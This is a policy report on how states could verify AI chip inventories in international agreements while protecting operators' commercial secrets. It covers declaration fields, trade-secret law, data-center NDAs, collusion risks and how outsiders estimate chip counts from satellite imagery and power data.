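# Protecting commercially sensitive information in national compute declarations

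## What a compute declaration contains and who would read it

A national compute declaration is a state's formal statement of how many AI chips are on its territory or under its control, what kinds they are, where they are and who holds them. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, and data centers usually install them by the thousand. Researchers study these declarations as part of work on how rival governments could agree to limit AI and check each other's compliance.

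The figures would come mostly from private firms. A firm that owns or runs the chips (the operator) gives its numbers to its government (the declaring state), which submits them to whoever checks the declaration (the verifier). The verifier may be another state, an international body or both. Operators have reason to object, because competitors could learn from a full inventory how much capacity a firm has, whom it serves and where it plans to build next. Foreign governments would be interested in the same information. The practical problem is to give the verifier enough to check the declaration while revealing as little else as possible. Proposed remedies range from publishing only totals to using cryptographic proofs about figures that stay hidden.

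### Why an agreement would count chips

States hesitate to accept a limit if they cannot tell whether others are keeping it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties fail to cooperate, even though both would gain, because neither can rely on the other. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent, which new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible.

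A limit on AI must apply to something outsiders can count. The main inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing hardware, and Harack and colleagues favor limiting hardware because it is physical and therefore easier to control in a way others can verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because a hidden site may be hard to find and partly because distributed training lets several data centers work on one model as if they were a single site.

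The procedure begins by locating the chips at one point in time, either through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the plants that make them. Security cameras or on-chip mechanisms then keep track of them. The initial self-report is in effect a compute declaration, and without it inspectors would have nothing to compare their count with.

Distributed training also increases the number of firms that would have to report. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium holding that could be combined with others for a large training run, and they conclude that verifiers may need to monitor even relatively small data centers. An agreement that covered only the largest operators would burden businesses less, but it would also be easier to evade.

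### The fields

There is no settled form for a compute declaration. A reasonably full one would have seven fields for each installation.

| Field | What it lets a verifier do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Put questions to the right firm and add up its sites |
| Site | Send an inspector, or look at satellite images |
| Chip model | Convert different chips into a common unit |
| Count | Add the holdings and compare them with the limit |
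| Power | Test whether the electricity supply fits the stated count |
| User | See who runs work on the chips, if not the operator |
| Planned additions | Estimate when the state will reach the limit |

Only the chip model and the number of chips are used to calculate total compute. Most of the other fields let someone check that total, and planned additions give advance warning. This matters for confidentiality because a field that isn't used in the calculation may still be essential to an inspector. People disagree about how sensitive these ownership data are, as the next section discusses.

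In November 2026 Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data center operations and chip use, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Data centers would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The trade ministry had trouble with the user field of such a declaration because it did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China.

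Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose such information, and most had confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation operators, which provide the building and its infrastructure to other firms, may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing. So an operator might leave the user field blank because a contract forbids disclosure or because it does not know who the users are. Tan advised setting up a secure and confidential reporting mechanism first.

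### A state with five operators

The rest of this report uses the example of a state with five operators, A to E. They hold 400,000, 250,000, 200,000, 100,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents respectively, or 1,000,000 in total. This unit expresses different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. An agreement limits the state to 1,200,000 H100-equivalents, its compute cap.

The declared total of 1,000,000 therefore puts the state 200,000 below its limit. That margin is equal to operator C's declared amount and four times operator E's. A verifier who doubted the figures would want to know how a state that had exceeded its limit could still produce a declaration with this total.

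### From the operator to the outside world

The data would probably travel in two steps, from firms to their government and then from one government to another. The US-China discussion about AI accidents gives a rough model. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how they protect sensitive information. Unlike incident reports, compute declarations would carry routine business data all year round.

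The operator's own government sees the most detail. It can compel firms to answer, and it needs entries for each site because it has to vouch for the total. In the example, it would see that operator B's 250,000 H100-equivalents are at, say, three sites, and it could send officials to any of them.

The next reader might be a custodian, a body trusted to hold detailed declarations and pass on only agreed conclusions. To choose sites for inspection, it needs nearly as much detail as the government has. It may not need customers' names if the agreement limits only the number of chips.

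A foreign state that is party to the agreement strictly needs to know only that the total does not exceed 1,200,000. It also needs a reason to believe this, which tends to require more detail. A list of sites it can photograph is much better evidence than a bare total from a rival government. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff: what a state shows to demonstrate compliance may make it less secure. They also note that under some agreements each state has to prove its own compliance while checking that of its peers. A government that demands a site list from the other side should therefore expect to provide one.

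The public needs the least detail. A yearly total, or a statement that the state is under the cap, would let legislators and journalists follow whether the agreement is holding. Anything published also reaches every competitor of operators A to E, including those in countries that never signed. The timing of disclosure could vary as well as the detail, since a state might seal its full declaration at the start and open it in parts later.

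### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction for the use of chips. In the paper, a verifier has to establish that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and, separately, that there are no undeclared uses. The second task covers both unexplained activity in known data centers and undeclared data centers.

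Suppose operator D declares 100,000 H100-equivalents but has 320,000. The state's actual total is then 1,220,000, which is over the cap. The result is the same if D truthfully reports 100,000 physical chips but gives the wrong model, and each chip is really worth 3.2 H100s. An inspector who counted the machines without opening any would not detect this.

Suppose all five entries are accurate but there is a sixth operator, F, with 220,000. Every line of the declaration would pass inspection, yet the state's true total would again be 1,220,000. Checking A to E will not reveal F, so the verifier has to look elsewhere, for instance at chip sales, power lines, satellite images or the testimony of people who work in the industry. The claim that a declaration is complete is a negative one, since it means that the state has no other chips. Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof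 for verifying negative claims" among the difficulties of AI verification.

The distinction between accuracy and completeness matters throughout this subject, because a method that protects secrets may help verify one but not the other, or neither. A cryptographic proof that five hidden numbers add up to less than 1,200,000 doesn't establish that the numbers are true or that there are only five of them.

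Completeness also depends on whose chips belong in which declaration. An American company may own chips in a Malaysian data center and rent them to a Chinese customer. The chips could count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership, or Chinese by use. The parties to an agreement would have to choose a rule, or some chips would be declared twice and others not at all. The scope of a declaration can also leave chips out. The Straits Times reports that Malaysia's planned disclosure would apply only to GPUs that fall under US export controls. An operator could comply in full and the register would still omit other AI chips that a compute cap might include.

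### Ownership and use

The declarations described so far cover ownership, meaning which chips exist and who holds them. A declaration of use would state what the chips compute, for example which hours went to training a new model and which to answering customers' queries. A cap on the number of chips needs only the ownership declaration, while a ban on training runs above a certain size needs both.

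Scher and Thiergart describe one way a use declaration could work, which they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of its chips' activities, and a verifier tests the registry, perhaps by re-running some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. The data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

If operator A's holding consists of 400,000 actual H100s, they supply 288 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A registry that accounts for 95 percent of this misses 14.4 million chip-hours, equivalent to 20,000 chips running day and night. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips over multiple months, so a 5 percent gap lasting a few months would allow the kind of use the agreement is supposed to prevent. The calculation also depends on the 400,000 figure being complete, because if the ownership declaration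 omits a chip, none of that chip's hours are counted.

Declaring how compute is used is more intrusive than declaring who owns it. Baker and colleagues describe confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", all of which a registry of activities would involve. Use is also harder to check than ownership. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately if they had access. Harack and colleagues judge that verification of rules on what data centers compute would fail today but could succeed after about five years of serious effort. The parties to a first agreement would therefore have good reason to start with ownership, whatever they hoped to regulate later.

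Export controls have recently moved toward regulating the use of chips. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop firms from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license to supply covered chips to any data center in the world that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or certain other places, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. That equals roughly 760 H100 chips at Nvidia's rating.

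Chips already in place can come under the rule when their users change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If operator C leased 1,000 of its H100s to a new Chinese client, it might need a license even though the figures in its ownership declaration would not change. BIS also expects exporters to obtain records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including who owns the customers. A refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

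### The position in December 2026

Nothing the United States and China announced between September and November 2026 requires either government to tell the other how many AI chips it holds. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September. Days later, after a summit in Washington, they made the dialogue a standing arrangement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

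US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller agenda in November. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he mentioned prompt warnings about serious incidents, best practices for testing advanced models before release, and keeping human judgment in command. He did not list chip inventories. No public report has surfaced of the dialogue covering compute reporting, and it is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned.

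Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have not yet written down a rule, so they are some way from exchanging the data needed to verify one.

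The compute reporting now advancing is one-way. The BIS rule adds license requirements for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts certain buyers with US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter reports the transactions. Malaysia's ministry is collecting customer data while it waits for Washington to clarify the rule, and the government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027. These measures may get operators used to reporting on their chips, but they do not show China what the United States holds or give the United States a declaration from China. China's foreign and commerce ministries have objected to the new rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents' next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected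 to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

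## What makes inventory data commercially sensitive

An operator that wants to keep its figures out of a declaration will probably call them trade secrets. Most trading nations have accepted the legal definition of that term in Article 39 of TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The definition has three conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that people in the relevant trade do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

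An inventory can meet the first condition even if rivals already know many of its entries, because the article protects information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". For example, competitors may know that operator B has a data center outside a certain town but not have a table of all B's sites with the chip models and counts at each.

### Capacity, customers and plans

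Total capacity has the weakest claim to commercial sensitivity, since firms often announce it themselves. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) says the company had over 5 gigawatts of data center capacity under development, which would run more than 2 million chips. ETCentric's *AWS Earmarking $50 Billion for Government AI Infrastructure* reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors the company had added 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months, more than any rival. A firm that promotes its size to investors can hardly argue that the total is valuable because it is secret. It has a better case for keeping the breakdown confidential, because rivals can't tell from a figure in gigawatts how many chips of each model are at each site.

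Customers' names are closer to the ordinary idea of a trade secret. A competitor that knew whom operator E served could make those clients a better offer. Operators' confidentiality agreements with clients, as in Malaysia, are evidence that they take reasonable steps to keep the names secret. Clients may also have their own reasons for secrecy, so the operator's consent to disclosure might not be enough. However, the largest relationships are often public. For example, OpenAI (2025) said its agreement with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years.

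Expansion plans are probably the most commercially sensitive inventory data, but only for a while. A landowner who learns that a large AI firm needs a particular field can raise the price. When OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new sites in September 2025, they gave the locations of four and said only that the fifth would be in the Midwest. About a month later, OpenAI said it would be in Wisconsin. Keeping a planned site secret loses most of its value once the developer has bought the land and applied for permits, so a declaration that reported additions after that would expose much less than one that reported them earlier.

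Meeting the three conditions would not excuse an operator from reporting. Article 39 lets firms stop others from obtaining or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", and a footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples. A government that collects figures under a reporting law commits neither breach. The protection would matter after the figures were reported, for example if a rival bought figures that it knew an official had leaked. It would probably not help against a rival that estimated the same figures from public evidence.

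The article's paragraph on data that firms must submit to governments covers only test data for the approval of new drugs and farm chemicals. A firm that wanted similar protection for a compute declaration would have to rely on other law, such as the secrecy rules that bind EU officials.

### Nondisclosure agreements

The usual way to keep data center plans secret is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to share it. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*.

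Developers want nondisclosure agreements for several reasons. In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026), Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, said that a developer usually approaches a town while still comparing sites and doesn't want neighboring towns to know which properties it is considering. It also wants to protect the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans. Developers have also told officials that they need to avoid breaking insider-trading rules, presumably because news of a large project could move a company's share price.

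Some of this secrecy is meant to keep information from landowners and governments rather than from competitors. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) points out that a developer negotiating under an NDA, or through an anonymous shell company, can get better terms on land and subsidies and make locations compete against each other. This is a reason to keep plans out of the press, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a foreign verifier who is bound to secrecy and has no part in the negotiations.

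The agreements are common, but they do not always keep a project secret. McDonald called a data center project the "worst kept secret ever" because the construction workers tell the whole town. Workers can reveal the location and perhaps the builder, but they are less likely to know who will rent the chips.

Public opposition has since made NDAs damaging to the companies that use them. In 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised to stop signing them with local governments or other public officials, but each promise was incomplete.

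Microsoft said in *Putting communities first*, published in March, that it would also end its existing agreements worldwide. Where the law allows, it will still ask local governments to withhold some documents from public-records requests, such as the detailed designs and security specifications it submits for building permits. It will also keep using NDAs when it buys land privately, according to GeekWire.

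Amazon followed on October 2, saying it would stop using confidentiality agreements with local governments. A day earlier, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, had asked it and three other companies for copies of their agreements. Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026) reports that the change applies only to new deals in the United States. Amazon did not answer a question from Wired about contractors that negotiate for it. This leaves a significant gap, because an official in Wharton County, Texas, had signed an agreement about an Amazon project with a contractor, VisionFirst Advisors.

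OpenAI promised on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, to drop nondisclosure agreements. The policy has narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets and covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026). Partners such as Oracle own much of the infrastructure OpenAI uses, as The Standard's *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters' view of data centers* notes, so the policy may exclude a good deal of it. Saxena found that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

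All three promises are voluntary. A water-policy advocate quoted in WisBusiness' *Water policy advocate calls for more transparency around data center projects* said that Microsoft could change its policy at any time. A Wisconsin legislator's bill to ban such agreements had stalled, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft's pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026).

Companies' promises to publish data center information suggest which fields of a declaration they could most easily disclose. OpenAI says it will publish electricity use for every site. Amazon has promised yearly figures on its energy consumption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion*. Suhail Tayeb, who teaches real estate at New York University, argues in Commercial Observer's *Secrecy Is Killing Data Center Deals* that expected power demand and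 general site plans were never trade secrets, though he accepts that some NDAs are justified. Keeping the site and power fields confidential is therefore becoming harder to justify. The reported commitments don't cover chip counts or customers' names.

The exceptions also have a legal use. An operator that told a town its planned chip count without a promise of confidentiality would struggle to show later that it had taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

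### Who would be harmed

The most familiar harm is that a rival gains an advantage. Suppose operator C learned that operator D planned to add 60,000 chips at a particular site next year. C could bid for the same land and grid connection, or sign D's likely clients to long contracts before the new chips arrived. The plan would be more useful to C than a current chip count, because C can't do much about chips D already has.

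A compute declaration could also be useful to a foreign government. Amazon plans to build nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for US government customers, including in the cloud regions it reserves for secret and top-secret work, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) describes these services as running from dedicated facilities. The total capacity is public, but a declaration that named the user at each site could show a foreign intelligence service which buildings to watch, or which to attack in a war. It would also contain economic intelligence, such as how far the country's largest firms depend on one imported chip model. Such exposure would harm the state and its citizens as well as the operator, so an operator's willingness to publish wouldn't settle whether the information should be published.

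Collusion is the least obvious harm, and it can happen without anyone stealing or misusing the figures. If the five operators in the example rent out their chips, they can all charge more when they all expand slowly, but each would gain by expanding while the others held back. An unspoken understanding to go slow is fragile unless each operator can see what the others are doing. States that want a compute cap have the same problem, and a reliable declaration would help both groups by letting each member check that the others are holding back.

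If a quarterly declaration listed each operator's holdings by name, an extra 20,000 chips at operator D would appear in the next issue. The others could respond by expanding too, and D, expecting this, might decide not to build. The operators could therefore limit expansion without communicating. This would be easier because A, B and C hold 85 percent of the chips, so only a few firms would have to show restraint. A national total would be much less useful to them, because 20,000 chips would add only 2 percent to a total of 1,000,000 and the total wouldn't identify who built.

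Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission may treat exchanges of current and future production capacity as restrictions of competition by object, which means it need not prove an effect on prices. For a firm that rents out computing, the number of chips it holds is close to being its production capacity. The guidelines also cover exchanges through a third party, and they treat properly aggregated data as less risky. An operator that reports to its government under a legal duty is not dealing with its competitors, so the danger arises if the figures reach those competitors, whether through a published register or a careless custodian.

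Operators who expect to lose business to a rival will resist disclosure, but those who expect it to help them collude to keep prices high may welcome it, and their customers would pay more. A government that relied on firms' complaints to decide what to withhold could therefore miss the risk of collusion.

### Are ownership data less sensitive than data on use?

Baker and colleagues argue that declarations of who owns AI chips are less sensitive than declarations of how they use them. Their reasoning, most of which is in a footnote, has three premises:

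1. A declaration of use would contain an AI company's core intellectual property, namely model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and algorithms. A declaration of ownership contains information about data centers.
2. Having the weights and algorithms directly confers economic benefits, and perhaps eventually strategic ones. Information about data centers is not as directly useful to competitors or adversaries.
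3. An adversary could use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Deterrence and shielding could reduce the danger further.

The first premise is largely true of the system they propose, in which declarations of use include weights, training code, and training and usage data. Copying the weights would let a thief run the model, but copying operator A's inventory would not give the thief any of A's chips. The contrast is less sharp for other designs. A registry that recorded only the hours each job took would expose much less than one containing the weights. An ownership declaration with all seven fields from the previous section would include customers and planned additions, which are much more revealing than the locations of data centers.

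The second premise, that inventory data is "not as directly useful" as information such as model weights, seems right. Firms publicly announce their data centers' power capacity but keep their model weights secret. Inventory figures also go out of date, since OpenAI's chief global affairs officer expects data center hardware to need updating every three to five years. But the NDAs are evidence that firms consider some data center information worth protecting, particularly the names of tenants and the sites they have not yet secured. A small operator could still suffer a serious loss if its largest client appears on the list.

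The footnote omits collusion, for which capacity data may be more sensitive than model weights, reversing the ranking. Five operators trying to keep rents high would want to know one another's current and planned capacity, which an ownership declaration contains. They would have no use for one another's model weights.

The third premise concerns only military targeting, where it has some force. If two hostile nuclear powers could accept that risk for missile bases, the locations of data centers may not be an insurmountable obstacle. Many data centers are also large buildings that their owners have already announced.

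The precedent fits private firms poorly. The American and Soviet governments owned the bases they disclosed, so each bore the consequences of its own decision to share the information. With compute, the government would decide, but operator D would bear much of the commercial harm. Unlike a missile base, operator D has competitors who might use the information to take its customers or bid against it for land, and deterrence wouldn't stop them.

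Each superpower also got the other's list in return. Operator D would get nothing comparable unless its government passed on the figures of foreign operators. Doing so would give competitors one another's capacity data, which competition law is meant to prevent, even if the trade might seem fair to D.

Baker and colleagues say that the confidentiality technologies they discuss for use declarations could also protect ownership declarations. Their argument is a reason to protect weights and code first, but it does not justify treating every field of an inventory alike. A count of installed chips is much less useful to a rival than the name of a client or the site of next year's expansion.

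## What rivals and foreign governments could infer from an inventory

A compute declaration reveals only what its readers could not already work out. If a competitor can estimate operator A's chips by counting the cooling fans outside its buildings, a declared count only makes that estimate more accurate. Harack and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. If one state's monitoring has already uncovered everything that a verification procedure might expose by accident, the other state loses no secrecy through the procedure. How much each declared field reveals therefore depends on how good the outside estimates are, and for large AI data centers they are quite good.

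### Estimating a data center from outside

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. Its analysts rely on the large amount of heat that AI chips give off. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

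Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify AI data centers. They first hear of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, then look for it in satellite images. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Permits can provide details that the images do not show. Operators normally need an air quality permit because diesel generators pollute the air, and the application may include the number and size of the generators, the blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

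The cooling equipment gives an estimate of IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure. Epoch has been able to check its cooling model against a known capacity only twice, and the model did well both times.

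Epoch's estimates of IT power are generally less exact. It expects 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 megawatts means the true figure is probably between 71 and 140. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, Epoch's model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Sites below 100 megawatts often go unnoticed.

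Public information about AI data centers has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later, Epoch AI covered 96 sites and estimated that they held 45 percent of world capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI's methods also work in China. For its *Huawei Horinger*, analysts used colored streaks left by moving fans in satellite images, and later water vapor above the cooling towers, to judge that a building in Inner Mongolia was running.

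Paying customers can learn more than the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data center model that uses satellite images. SynMax, another commercial service, advertises thermal drone surveys that confirm whether a building is operating. A large competitor can thus start from a better estimate than the public one, and a government with its own satellites and spies can start from an even better one.

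### Eight buildings in Abilene

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is among the most closely watched in the world. Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a dated estimate for each of the site's eight buildings.

Epoch concluded that Building 1 was fully operational around September 26, 2025. Cars were neatly parked beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Crusoe had announced that the first phase was live, Oracle had been delivering racks since June, and a 200-megawatt substation could supply both buildings. Epoch estimated that Building 1 held about 50,000 chips, equivalent to 127,000 H100s, with 103 megawatts of IT power. Its six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building for total power, including cooling, and Epoch used 147.

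On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 megawatts, to its customer. That is exactly 103 megawatts per building, the figure Crusoe had already disclosed. Oracle's figure therefore confirms Crusoe's disclosure, but it provides little evidence of how accurately anyone can estimate power from a satellite image.

Outsiders are much less sure about dates. Epoch estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 were running by May 23, 2026. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still offline in June. The two buildings hold about 255,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than everything operator B owns in the five-operator example.

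The estimates for Buildings 7 and 8 are more doubtful. Epoch noticed that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so it assumed the same seven-month delay and estimated a start in early November. But Epoch's own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, which would make the delay eight months and move the date to late November. Oracle gave no date. A quarter of Epoch's current total of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents for the site therefore rests on an extrapolation.

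A rival reading a truthful declaration dated November 1 would learn whether that last quarter was running, but almost nothing new about the site's location, owner, user or power supply.

### From power to a chip count

Suppose a declaration gives only a site's total power, 100 megawatts. Some of that goes to cooling and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. At 1.2, about 83 megawatts remain for computing.

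The next step is to divide by the power each installed chip needs, which is well above the chip's own rating. Nvidia's GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.14 for network switches and other shared equipment. That makes 2.44 kilowatts per chip:

83,000 kW ÷ (1.4 kW × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 34,000 chips

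Each GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s under Epoch's conversion, so the site would have some 86,000 H100-equivalents.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.12 kilowatts per GB300 already includes a share of the cooling, so dividing the full 100 megawatts by it gives 47,000 chips. (Dividing the 83 megawatts by 2.12 would subtract the cooling twice.) The gap between this and Epoch's estimate probably comes from the overheads, since Epoch took its own from the older GB200. A declared count would remove the doubt for a reader who knows the exact power and chip model but still has two credible estimates almost 40 percent apart.

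Without the chip model, the range of estimates is wider. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies that by 1.82 to account for the equipment around it, so 83 megawatts could run about 65,000 of them. Huawei's chips do less computation with the same electricity. Epoch estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, and at that ratio the example site would have only 40,000. The same power supply could therefore support 40,000 H100-equivalents or 86,000.

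Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the world's largest AI data center by power but not by computing capacity. It has 1,037 megawatts and the equivalent of 818,000 H100 chips, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has 946 megawatts and the equivalent of 1,112,000.

An estimate of a site's chip count also depends on which power figure the operator reports. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so someone who took the average from a yearly electricity bill to be the site's capacity would undercount the chips by a fifth or more.

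### Chip models, suppliers and costs

Analysts usually guess the chip model from a data center's owner and opening date. Epoch assumes that a Google data center opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, and that a Microsoft one opened by mid-2025 uses Nvidia B200s. It allows three months between a chip's sale and its installation.

Declaring each chip's model and installation date would remove the need to guess them, and would also show how a supplier had allocated a scarce product. If operator C's 200,000 H100-equivalents all turned out to be GB300s, its competitors would know that Nvidia had supplied C with about 79,000 of them. If the dates showed that most arrived in a quarter when operator D's order was late, D could raise this with its supplier. There is already a market for such information: SemiAnalysis sells estimates of how many accelerators of each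 type individual customers have installed, though the accuracy of those estimates is harder to judge.

A declaration would help outsiders least in estimating a site's cost. Epoch assumes $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, regardless of which chips are installed. At those rates, the example site's 83 megawatts would have cost about $2.2 billion to equip and $1 billion to build. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* summarizes a Brookings analysis that gives a similar rate for IT equipment, $5.6 billion for a 200-megawatt campus. A rival can already make this estimate. It would also like to know the discount the operator negotiated, but an inventory does not contain prices.

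Knowing which chips an operator has helps a rival estimate its running costs. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a GB300 at about $2.31 an hour for a very large buyer, compared with a retail rental price of $5.00. A rival could use such figures to estimate how far the operator could cut its prices before losing money, though nobody has shown that firms set prices this way.

Foreign governments would use counts of each chip type to look for smuggling and to assess domestic chip production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought foreign chips equivalent to just over 460,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. If China declared far more foreign chips than that on its territory, American officials would suspect smuggling. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need in large amounts, to be the main limit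 on Huawei's output until about 2028. A declared stock of new Huawei chips would show how much that limit had held back production.

Policy arguments already use such estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China, partly on the ground that three million of them would exceed what China could produce domestically until at least 2028. An official Chinese inventory would provide a firmer number for that debate, which may be a reason for China to withhold it.

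### Sites, operators and users

Leaving out the operator's name protects little if an inventory lists the site of a large data center, because the operator can usually be identified from the site. When Epoch's analysts read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and recognized the company's buildings by comparing them with a site in Indiana. Anyone with a declared address could make the same kind of comparison to identify the operator.

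The user is much harder to identify from outside. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret. Epoch's *Google Omaha* entry lists the user as Google DeepMind but marks this "speculative". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it, since many are available through the cloud.

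At a site with a single tenant, the declared chip count shows the tenant's capacity there, even if the declaration doesn't name the tenant. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, for example, says that SoftBank and Oracle will own the hardware at the various Stargate sites, but that all the sites will serve OpenAI. Suppose operator E rents its only building to one AI company. A competitor that learns of the lease from a press release can then work out from E's entry how many chips the tenant uses, and any change in that number.

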